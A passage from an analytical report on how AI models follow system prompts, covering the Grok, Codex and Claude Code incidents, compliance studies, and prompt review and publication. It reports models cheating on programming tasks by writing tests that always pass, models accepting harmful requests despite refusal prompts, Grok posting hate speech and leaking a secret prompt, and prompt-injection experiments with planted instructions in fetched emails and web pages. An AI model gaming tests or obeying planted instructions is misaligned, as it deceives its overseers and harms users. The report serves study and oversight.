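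One answer did change completely. When asked for a one-word verdict on goblins, GPT-5.5 answered "Bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "Good" all ten times with the prompt that forbids it to talk about them. The ban may have had nothing to do with this, since the prompt also added 3,500 other words, including instructions about personality. It seems unlikely that anyone at OpenAI checked for this change before release.

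Experiments on other trained habits suggest that a ban might hide most of a habit without removing it. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept every harmful request. When a system prompt told it to refuse them, it still accepted 26.2 per cent, while the original model accepted none with the same prompt.

In another of their experiments, a ban on cheating didn't help. A model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by supplying its own test, which always passed. It cheated on 41.8 per cent of tasks with no system prompt and on 53.6 per cent with one that prohibited cheating, though the figures varied too much between runs to show that the ban made things worse. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise found models cheating at games after explicit prohibitions. The goblin ban may well have worked better, because avoiding a handful of words is probably easier than giving up a strategy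 that training has rewarded.

Changing the training can do more than adding a line to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues repeated the goblin training, but penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour when it had no system prompt. In one model, the share of replies mentioning goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent, while the model kept the habit under the prompt where it was intended. A method like this might have let OpenAI keep a whimsical Nerdy personality without goblins appearing elsewhere, but it has to be in place before the habit spreads.

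A prompt line also affects only the product that contains it. In May 2026 a writer for the Apple newsletter TidBITS was discussing a presentation with ChatGPT when it began mentioning goblins, including "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) treats this as a failed repair, but the ban that OpenAI described was in Codex. Earlier mentions of goblins also led to later ones, since a later reply referred back to "the same file-format goblin". The writer finally added a ban to the instructions that ChatGPT reads before each of his conversations.

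OpenAI's ban is worded far more broadly than the habit it was meant to fix. It covers all animals, which matters little in a programming assistant but could do real harm in the garden shop's bot. If a customer asks what has been shredding her cabbages overnight, the most likely answer is slugs, followed by pigeons. Both are relevant, but she has mentioned neither, so a model that applied "absolutely and unambiguously" literally might leave them out and give her advice about the soil instead.

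## Controlled tests of how models follow system prompts

Anthropic measured a 3 per cent drop in Claude Code, but no other company has published a count of failures with its old prompt and its new one. Laboratory experiments provide such counts but are less realistic. Most test rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a banned word, and they rarely use the model that failed in public.

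### When the user contradicts the system prompt

Two studies from early 2025 found that models did not follow system prompts reliably. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and found that they did not consistently put system prompt instructions ahead of conflicting user messages, even on simple matters of formatting. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reported that models often overlooked relevant safeguards, although further training on realistic examples helped considerably.

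The best newer models seldom follow a user's request that conflicts with the system prompt. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested such conflicts in 499 scenarios, each run five times on 32 models and settings. In one kind of scenario, the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6 per cent of the time. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3 per cent, Grok 4.20 scored 92.7 and Qwen 3, an open model with 235 billion weights, scored 60.4. Each scenario contains only one message from the user, so the test doesn't show whether a model would keep following a rule if the user argued for an hour.

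Compliance varied widely between kinds of rule. Models stayed within the permitted topics and opinions 93.8 per cent of the time, but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2 per cent of the time. Grok 4.20 obeyed rules about format in 98.2 per cent of runs, but rules against disclosing information in only 68.5 per cent. The lower figure is consistent with the February incident, when an earlier Grok printed a system prompt that included an instruction not to reveal it.

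Models followed rules more often when the prompt was firmer. In 99 matched scenarios, they kept to a plainly stated rule 78.3 per cent of the time, and 93.2 per cent when the prompt also told them to ignore attempts to override it. (xAI made this kind of fix when it added "even when asked" to the line against Grok 4 looking itself up.) The score fell to 85.0 per cent when a third version also prescribed how to refuse. Models then had to give the prescribed refusal as well as keep the rule, so they may not have broken the rule more often.

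A model can also follow a system prompt over a conflicting user message for reasons unrelated to the system prompt's priority. For example, a model that tends to write bulleted lists anyway will seem to obey a system prompt that asks for them. To control for this, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, also ran tests with both conflicting instructions in the user's message. They used 41 pairs of opposite instructions, such as past tense against present tense, and sent 114,800 prompts to each of eight open models.

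When nothing contradicted an instruction, every model followed it at least 94 per cent of the time. When the system prompt and the user's message conflicted, models followed the system prompt between 10 and 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In these conflicts, Gemma-4-31B was 45 percentage points more likely to follow an instruction if it was in the system prompt rather than the user's message, while Llama-3.1-8B was 29 points less likely to do so. Most of these models are much smaller than a commercial chatbot, and the instructions concern only form and style.

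The July incident involved a third source of text, other people's posts. McCauley and colleagues also planted instructions in material that a model fetched with a tool, such as an email or a web page. Models resisted these instructions 69.6 per cent of the time on average, but only 49.8 per cent when the instruction concerned the form of the answer. Grok 4.20 resisted 31.0 per cent of all planted instructions when its system prompt gave no warning about such material, and 88.9 per cent when the prompt gave a detailed warning.

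This supports the idea that fetched posts can set the tone of a reply. But the hostile threads in July mostly gave Grok a tone to imitate rather than instructions to follow, and xAI had instructed it in the prompt to reflect that tone.

### How compliance falls as instructions accumulate

A prompt with eighty rules is harder to obey than one with eight, partly for arithmetic reasons. If a model follows each of n instructions with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.99, the model follows all of ten instructions 90 per cent of the time, but all of eighty only 45 per cent of the time.

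In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five of the rules were always the same, such as an exact number of paragraphs and a required closing sentence. The others required or forbade particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules, and a program checked them.

| Rules | All followed if p = 0.95 | All followed if p = 0.99 | All followed if p = 0.9936 | Claude Sonnet 5, measured |
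|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 81.8% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 40 | 12.9% | 66.9% | 77.4% | 23.8% |
| 80 | 1.7% | 44.8% | 59.9% | 0% |

Sonnet 5's result with ten rules is what we would expect if it had a 0.9936 chance of following each rule, independent of the others. At that rate, about three in five essays would be perfect with 80 rules. Sonnet 5 wrote no perfect essays with 80 rules, and each of the other four models wrote perfect essays 2 per cent of the time or less.

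The formula assumes that p stays the same however many rules there are, but it probably doesn't. p would have to fall to about 0.965 to produce Sonnet 5's 23.8 per cent with 40 rules. Yet most of the added rules were easier than the five fixed ones, so p should have risen slightly if the number of rules made no difference.

The formula also assumes that following one rule doesn't affect the chance of following another. In Eliav's essays, every required word takes up part of a limited word count, so obeying one rule can make another harder to follow. When rules interfere with each other like this, a model follows all of them less often than the formula predicts.

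Failures to follow rules can also cluster, which makes full compliance more common than it would be if the failures were independent. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with between 1 and 12 rules drawn from 36 types, using a program to make 369,753 checks. With eight rules, the models obeyed each one 40.7 per cent of the time and all eight 5.7 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.08 per cent if failures were independent.

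Vasileva nevertheless calls the failures nearly independent, because two rules given to the same model fail together only slightly more often than they would by chance. Much of the gap may come from averaging strong and weak models. Suppose one model obeys each rule 70 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, independently in both cases. Their average is 40 per cent, so the formula predicts that all eight rules will be obeyed 0.07 per cent of the time. But the stronger model alone obeys all eight 5.8 per cent of the time, which makes the average for the two models 2.9 per cent. Some rules also depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an essay with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule about the number of sentences.

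How many rules a model can follow depends heavily on the rules. GPT-5.5, the best of the models Vasileva tested, followed all of its rules at once less than half the time when there were seven, but those rules included writing palindromic sentences and hiding messages in the text. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) gave 20 models an easier task, writing a business report that contained every word on a list. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68 per cent of them.

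A year later, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported that the newer models it tested included all 500 listed words in their reports, and that GPT-5.5 included about 99 per cent of 5,000. At that rate each report would still miss about 50 words, so hardly any would include them all. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI software, made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5. Its result also doesn't show that a model could obey 5,000 rules about behaviour, since including a listed word is about the simplest instruction there is.

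In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) studied which instructions clash. They gave three models up to 20 instructions at a time and collected about 300 answers for each number of instructions. Given one instruction, all three models obeyed it about 96 per cent of the time. Given twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed 60 per cent of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43 per cent and GPT-5-mini 20 per cent. In one answer, GPT-5-mini obeyed an instruction to write in JSON, a data format, and this alone made it break four of the other seven instructions.

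But Anand and Chattaraj drew the instructions at random from a pool of 22, in which 15 of the 231 possible pairs contradict each other outright. One instruction asks for at most 50 words, for example, and another for at least 150. A set of twenty would contain about 12 such pairs on average, so even a perfect model could not obey everything. The more interesting finding is that about 12 per cent of the compatible pairs also failed more often than their separate failure rates predict. (The paper's own margin of error, 4.6 to 11.6 per cent, does not quite include that figure.)

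These experiments bear on whether the length limits in the Claude Code incident did harm simply by adding more instructions. In Vasileva's tests, each added rule lowered Claude Opus 4.7's success rate per rule by about 2.3 per cent. The closeness to Anthropic's figure of 3 per cent is probably a coincidence, because Vasileva counted broken rules and Anthropic scored programming.

Evidence on whether extra instructions harm a model's performance on the task itself is mixed. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) added up to six style rules to 500 short programming problems. The models broke more of the rules as the number grew, but their code passed its tests about as often as before. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment in which a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93 to 27 per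 cent. That experiment is the closest laboratory match to Claude Code, where a rule about messages led to worse programs. The programming result suggests that added rules don't always have this effect, though the models tested were older and the problems far shorter than the jobs people give Claude Code.

### Rewording and reordering

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) made nine close variants of each of 541 tasks, some reworded and some with a changed or added detail. A model got credit for a task only if it passed the original and all nine variants. According to Kutomanov, this requirement lowered scores by up to 61.8 per cent, and by 18.3 per cent for GPT-5, the most consistent model.

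Those figures exaggerate the effect of wording if answers also vary from run to run, because a model with ten chances to fail will fail more often than a model with one. If a model passed each version 97.8 per cent of the time, with failures occurring at random, requiring it to pass all ten would lower its score by about 18 per cent even if wording made no difference.

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) tested something closer to an ordinary prompt edit. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 1,000 work tasks by whether AI could affect them, first with one system prompt and then with three rewordings that kept every definition and threshold. Between 11 and 16 per cent of the labels changed, depending on the rewording. Some of those changes may again be ordinary variation between runs, and the rewordings also reordered the sections.

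The largest change was in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested without a set task in a simulated education service. The model said it needed an instruction in 60 per cent of runs with the original prompt, in none with one rewording, and in all with another. Each version had only ten runs, but chance would almost never produce a difference as large as that between none and all ten. Other habits of the model, such as rereading files and rarely writing any, persisted under every rewording.

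Other studies found that rewording had little effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 questions and reworded versions of them, and detected no reliable shift in what the models chose to address first. In *KairosAgent* (2026), rewording the system prompt's tool policy changed accuracy by at most 1.95 percentage points, raising it in two subject areas and lowering it in the third.

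These results are compatible if wording matters mainly when a model is almost equally likely to behave in either of two ways. The Qwen model that asked for instructions in 60 per cent of runs was in that position, and a small change in wording was enough to settle its behaviour either way. The closest public example is Grok 4, which behaved differently when Willison asked whom "one" should support in a war, though he had reworded the user's question, not the system prompt.

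Vasileva shuffled the rules for every essay and found that their order made almost no difference. In Anand and Chattaraj's experiment, sorting twenty instructions by category changed two of the models' scores by only a point, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62.7 to 50.1 per cent. Padding the prompt without reordering anything lowered its score to 48.6 per cent. Many of the instructions contradicted each other, so the order may have affected which ones the model followed. For instance, a model that gives priority to the JSON instruction fails to follow nine others.

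The layout of a system prompt can also affect how well a model follows it. Eliav gave his models the same 80 rules as plain lines, as prose and as a table. Compared with plain lines, Gemini Flash scored 10.7 points lower with prose and 15.0 points lower with a table, while the other four models stayed within 2.5 points. Many of the failed replies contained no essay, only what looked like a fragment of the model's own checking of the rules. This is a clear case of brittle following, since only the layout changed. A developer who tested the new layout only on the other four models would have missed the drop.

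### Irrelevant text that leaks into answers

Grok's replies about South Africa in May 2025 fairly closely resemble a problem studied in research on chatbots' memory. Companies often store facts about a user, such as their diet or job, and put them into the system prompt of later conversations. Each fact is then present for every question, relevant or not.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 200 questions, each with a system prompt containing 4 to 16 such facts, none of which was needed for the answer. They collected three answers to each question, and another model judged whether the facts had influenced them. The median failure rate was 53 per cent.

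That is not the rate in ordinary conversation, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of facts and questions that caused failures, then kept those that also caused failures in models outside the search. Using a model as the judge is another weakness. Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o passed 65.7 per cent of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a program passed only 21.3 per cent. Their judge was too lenient, and one that looks for irrelevant facts could be too lenient or too strict.

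*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes leaks in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then adds advice based on unrelated details of the user's profile. Grok's reply about HBO had the same form, giving the correct number of name changes and then a paragraph on white genocide.

The facts in PersistBench describe the user and don't tell the model to do anything, which is an important difference from an instruction to treat a claim as true. Such an instruction is more demanding and may leak more into unrelated answers. It may also leak less, because the model is less likely to mistake it for something the user would like to hear about. The reproduction that The News Minute reported did use an instruction. A better test would put one line about South Africa into a system prompt, ask a thousand unrelated questions, and then repeat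 this with "only if the user asks about it" added to the line.

Experiments with stored preferences suggest that a condition such as "when relevant" would help without solving the problem. *BenchPreS* (2026) tested an added instruction to use suitable preferences and suppress the others. Every model then applied fewer preferences where they didn't belong, but the improvement varied greatly in size. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025), telling Llama models to ignore irrelevant information in the user's message had no consistent effect on how much the message's emotional tone influenced their answers. A developer who adds such a condition to a line therefore still has to test the line on questions where it isn't relevant.

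### Whether forbidding something makes it more likely

The goblin ban in Codex put the word "goblins" into the context of every programming session. Tests of compliance give little support to the suspicion that such a ban reminds a model of what it should avoid. In Vasileva's experiment, models avoided a forbidden word 98 per cent of the time when this was the only rule, and 90 per cent of the time on average over all the tests. Of the 36 types of rule, compliance with this one fell least when other rules were added. Models obeyed a ban on a letter only about half the time.

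However, a ban can backfire even if models usually obey it. Suppose models told not to write "goblin" still use it in 2 per cent of essays. The ban has worked well if they would otherwise use the word in half of their essays, but it has doubled the word's use if they would otherwise use it in 1 per cent. An experimenter therefore has to count the word with and without the ban, on topics where the user doesn't mention it. McCauley and colleagues' scenarios can't settle the question either, because the user tries to make the model produce the forbidden word or discuss the forbidden topic. Zhao and colleagues' results with a ban on cheating varied too much to settle it.

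*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) provides better evidence on repair lines in general. It searched Claude models for habits picked up in training and applied in the wrong situations, then repeated the search with Anthropic's published system prompts in the context. The second search still found some of these habits, but far fewer, and they were harder to reproduce. This matches the incidents in which xAI and OpenAI used prompt lines to hold back trained behaviour. It doesn't show what a single ban can do, since Anthropic's prompts are long and describe the desired behaviour in detail.

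### Whether an instruction about tone weakens refusals

None of the experiments described here directly tests xAI's explanation of the July failure, that three lines about Grok's manner led it to post hate speech. McCauley and colleagues gave every model a role to play, but they did not compare its refusals with and without the role. Usama and Chang measured how character prompts change a model's internal activity, which is different from measuring refusals. CNN's test of Grok 4 is closer, but the user in that test explicitly asked for a hateful tone, and xAI's lines did not mention one.

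An experimenter could test the effect of xAI's three lines directly and at little expense by collecting several hundred hostile threads, each ending in a question that invites a hateful answer. The threads would go to a model with four prompts: an ordinary one, the same prompt with xAI's lines, the same prompt with three neutral lines of equal length, and one with both xAI's lines and an explicit rule against hate speech. If refusals fell only with the second prompt, xAI's lines about tone would be to blame, and the explicit rule would have been enough to counteract them. If refusals fell just as much with the neutral lines, the content of xAI's instructions would matter less than the company said.

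## How faulty edits passed review and how they were caught

Software companies usually have a second employee read a change before it goes live, a practice called code review. xAI applied code review to Grok's system prompt as well as its software, but it stopped none of the three Grok failures of 2025. Anthropic's length limits for Claude Code passed several weeks of testing.

| Failure | How the change got through | Who noticed | How long it lasted |
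|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An employee made it without asking, and reviewers missed it | Users | Start unknown; xAI removed the line the day users found it |
| Grok, May 2025 | Somebody got round code review | Users | Hours, from about 3:15 AM Pacific time |
| Grok, July 2025 | A software update brought back old instructions | Users and, by xAI's account, staff | 16 hours |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Weeks of tests found no harm | Staff, while looking into users' complaints | Four days |

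Users caught the February and May edits because Grok printed the text or behaved bizarrely. xAI fixed both quickly, but relying on the public to review edits means that faulty ones are caught only after they go live.

Nobody could have caught the length limits that way, since a loss of a few per cent doesn't show in a single session. Anthropic says users' reports and reproducible examples led it to the faults in Claude Code. But the complaints began with two earlier faults, and Anthropic tested the prompt line by line as part of the wider investigation that followed. Without the earlier faults, the limits might well have stayed in the prompt much longer than four days.

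### xAI's promises of May 2025

xAI made three promises after Grok's replies about South Africa, less than eight weeks before Grok praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists them: xAI would publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review, and set up a team to look around the clock for bad replies that its automated systems had missed.

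xAI could have kept the promise about review to the letter and still had that failure. Neumann and colleagues write that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" for the hate speech in July, but that was its explanation in May. In July it blamed an update to its own software, which had put retired instructions back into the prompt. An engineer reviewing the update would have seen changes to code, and perhaps not one word of the instructions it was about to revive.

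A simple check might have caught this. Before releasing the July rewrite, the garden shop's programmer could have had the old and new software each assemble the complete text for the same made-up customer, then used a program to compare the two texts. The Christmas instructions would have shown up as a block of added lines, even though nobody had touched the prompt file. The check only works if the made-up customer triggers the fault, so the programmer would want several, including one who tags the bot in somebody else's thread.

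It is harder to say whether xAI kept its promise about monitoring. The faulty update went live at about 11 PM, when a night shift should have been most useful, but the worst replies seem to date from the next day. xAI said its staff noticed the problem that morning, but it did not switch the bot off until 3:13 PM, at least three hours later. Monitoring may have worked, and xAI may have been slow to decide to switch the bot off.

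Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has since accused the company of resisting safety work. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim, now president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sued in June 2026. Kim says that Musk expected appropriate safety testing, but that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor, rejected safety mechanisms for Grok. According to the suit, Ba fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. The allegations in the press report don't specifically concern prompt edits.

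xAI did run some tests with the right prompt. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) states that the company evaluated both versions of that model with its production system prompt, meaning the one in the actual product. But a test at launch covers the prompt as it stands at launch, and xAI had edited the X bot's prompt on at least three days within one week that July.

### Six months of published prompts

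xAI kept its promise to publish, with gaps, for about six months.

During that time the repository (a public store of files with a record of every change) was useful because it let Neumann and colleagues reprint dated excerpts from the July edits, including one in which xAI deleted a line describing Grok as "okay with vulgarity". When xAI changed the prompt to stop Grok 4 consulting Musk's opinions, it said it had put the details on GitHub "for transparency", and Willison (2025) could link to the exact lines.

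Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) compared eight AI companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading models. At the time, xAI's repository covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and X's "Explain" feature. It also contained text that xAI prepended to API requests, so by that autumn at least some API users were getting Grok with xAI's instructions added.

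The best-known omission from xAI's published prompts is the line about offending the politically correct, which xAI blamed in July. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, called the manual process inadequate and proposed that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. Employees could then no longer forget to update it, but it might still have missed the July instructions if xAI's old text was in the code rather than in a prompt file. To reliably include them, the repository would have to publish the final prompt that the software assembled.

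xAI then stopped updating its prompts repository. The company's list of repositories, as of September 2026, dates the last change to 18 November 2025, the day after it released Grok 4.1. xAI was still updating other repositories that September, including the one for X's feed. It had also released newer models since November, including Grok 4.6, which AI Toolbox's *50 Best Grok Prompts for 2026 (Copy and Paste)* dates to 12 August 2026. xAI is very unlikely to have run all of these models on the November 2025 prompts.

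The same list shows 66 open issues, which are comments or reports of faults, and 27 proposed edits awaiting a decision, though some may be jokes or spam. xAI had offered the repository as a place for the public to comment on every change, but it published no changes there for ten months.

In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. xAI's old prompt files were still online, so his remark is fair only if outdated prompts don't count. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024.

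In July 2026 xAI released all the code for its programming assistant, Grok Build, presumably including its prompt. Willison (2026) reports in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that users had just discovered the program could upload entire folders to xAI's servers, in one case with a password database inside.

### Anthropic's controls of April 2026

After the length limits got past its tests, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines one at a time to learn what each does. It also told its developers to restrict a change meant for one model to that model, which it had not done with the length limits. Any change that might make the model less capable will get a soak period, during which it runs for a while before full release, and then a gradual rollout.

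Waiting longer would probably not have prevented Anthropic's problem in April, since its own staff had already used the limits for weeks. Anthropic has also promised that a larger share of employees will use the exact public version of Claude Code. This may matter more, because the leaked source code suggests that staff had a noticeably different prompt in the spring.

A gradual rollout lets Anthropic compare users who have the new line with users who don't, in the same week and on the same model. Suppose 70 per cent of sessions succeed with the old prompt and 67 per cent with the new one. Anthropic would need about 3,800 sessions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A popular product collects that many quickly. But it is hard to know which sessions succeeded, because real requests, unlike test tasks, come with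 no automatic check. Anthropic would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how often users undo the model's edits.

Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. The bug that deleted Claude's old reasoning had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by staff. Anthropic later gave the reviewer the faulty change again, along with the related code. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and didn't measure how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on sound code. Still, xAI's July fault also came from a code change, and a reviewer that reads the surrounding software has a better chance of spotting such a fault than one that reads only the changed lines.

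Outsiders can see from a date on GitHub that xAI stopped publishing, but they have no comparable way to check whether Anthropic runs its new evaluations, because those happen inside the company.

### How much text there is to review

Patsakis and colleagues studied 407 system prompts from 62 companies, taken from four public collections in the summer of 2026. Most had leaked or been pieced together by users, so they may be incomplete or wrong. Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words, and those for coding agents averaged 3,878. One prompt for Anthropic's Cowork, an assistant that carries out office tasks, was 34,900 words long.

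The best evidence on how fast prompts change comes from the dated versions that Anthropic publishes. On average, Anthropic added or removed 1,319 words in the prompt from one Sonnet release to the next, and 1,424 from one Opus release to the next. A replaced word counts twice, as a removal and an addition, so if every change were a replacement, a new Sonnet release would replace about 660 words, nearly a quarter of the 2,882 in Sonnet 4.6's published prompt.

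It is less clear whether the prompts grew steadily. The paper gives an average net change of 362 words per Sonnet release. This average presumably counts additions and cuts alike, and some releases must have shortened the text, because eleven increases of that size would add almost 4,000 words, more than the whole of Sonnet 4.6's published prompt.

Leaked versions of Claude's prompts seem to change by about 15,000 words per version, while the leaked Grok prompts changed by 1,940. Patsakis and colleagues don't treat the Claude figure as a record of Anthropic's edits, since one user may have extracted the tool instructions and another may not have.

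The line that harmed Claude Code was 22 words long, and a reviewer faced with 1,300 changed words could easily miss it. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines also can't tell whether a new one conflicts with another three thousand words away. Patsakis and colleagues found that 286 of the 407 prompts contained both language asking for brevity and language asking for thoroughness, and that 85 contained instructions to ask clarifying questions and instructions not to. These aren't necessarily contradictions, because the software only searched for phrases and two such instructions may apply to different situations.

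The paper recommends treating prompts like software by keeping every version, repeating a fixed set of tests after each change, and using a program to look for contradictions and outdated references. Fixed tests would probably have caught the May edit to Grok, but Anthropic's tests missed the problem with the length limits until the company added a wider range of tests.

### What readers can learn from a published prompt

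Igor Babuschkin of xAI said the company left Grok's prompts open because users should be able to see "what it is we're asking Grok to do". Most of the 109 people Neumann and colleagues surveyed also wanted that kind of openness. Publishing prompts also lets outsiders test them, as the New York Times did with Grok's dated prompts. If publishing is automatic, it may also deter an employee from quietly adding an instruction that favours the boss.

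Companies also have reasons to keep their prompts secret. Neumann and colleagues mention protecting proprietary methods, resisting attacks that plant instructions in the context, and keeping users from working out how to get round safety rules. These concerns are legitimate, but secrecy offers weak protection. Patsakis and colleagues studied a collection of mostly leaked prompts and found many that told the model not to reveal them.

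The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in their report on each model. That report goes to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can see the prompt even if the company won't show it to competitors.

A published prompt may not be the one in use, as xAI's July apology showed. Asking the chatbot to recite its prompt is an unreliable check if it can search the web, because it may find the published copy and recite that. Willison raised this possibility about Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok in July 2025. One user reported that it refused to show its prompt, though this may have been only a display fault. Another got it to print what looked like the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which it may have found through a search.

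A published prompt can also leave out the faulty instruction. In the five pairs of Claude prompts that Patsakis and colleagues compared, instructions about tools made up 17 per cent of the published text and 57 per cent of the leaked text. According to the user who publicised it, Grok's instruction to ignore critics of Musk and Trump was in the part of the prompt that dealt with search results. If xAI had published only a core prompt in February 2025, as Anthropic does, readers might not have found the instruction there.

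Even a complete and current prompt doesn't show how the model will respond to it. In January 2026, during a scandal over sexual images of minors made with Grok, an Ars Technica article, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, examined the safety rules in xAI's repository. The rules forbade helping anyone who clearly intended to create such material, and put this above all other instructions. They also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. The article argued that this could make abusive images more likely. That worry is sensible, because the two rules conflict whenever the user's intention is unclear. But the rules don't show how often Grok complied with abusive requests, or whether a separate filter blocked some of the results. They were also two months old by then, and xAI may have been using different ones.

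### What an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues list the system prompt among the things investigators need to find the cause of an incident involving an AI agent. Investigators also need timestamped logs of all inputs and outputs for the model and the software around it. They need the exact model version, settings such as temperature, and change logs for both the model and the software. In serious cases, they may need access to the system itself to rerun the incident.

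Records like these could settle most of the open questions about July 2025. The logs would show whether any of the eleven old instructions was already in Grok's context when it blamed "Jewish executives" for Hollywood's films, at least a day before the update that supposedly restored them. The change log would show whether xAI had switched to a newer model that week. With access to the system, an outsider could repeat xAI's ablations and count the results.

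Much of this information is sensitive because logs contain users' conversations. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest including redacted logs in incident reports and giving fuller records to investigators who ask. Privacy is a weaker objection to sharing the Grok bot's logs, because its conversations took place in public on X. Companies also have little incentive to share findings that embarrass them, and public databases of AI incidents draw largely on news reports. For the May failure, Ezell and colleagues had to rely on xAI's statement as quoted in the press.

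Companies also delete records. When the paper came out in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer if they violated its rules. The first of the three Claude Code faults began on 4 March 2026, and Anthropic removed the last on 20 April, 47 days later. Under the 30-day rule, records from the first two weeks would have been deleted by then unless someone had chosen to keep them.
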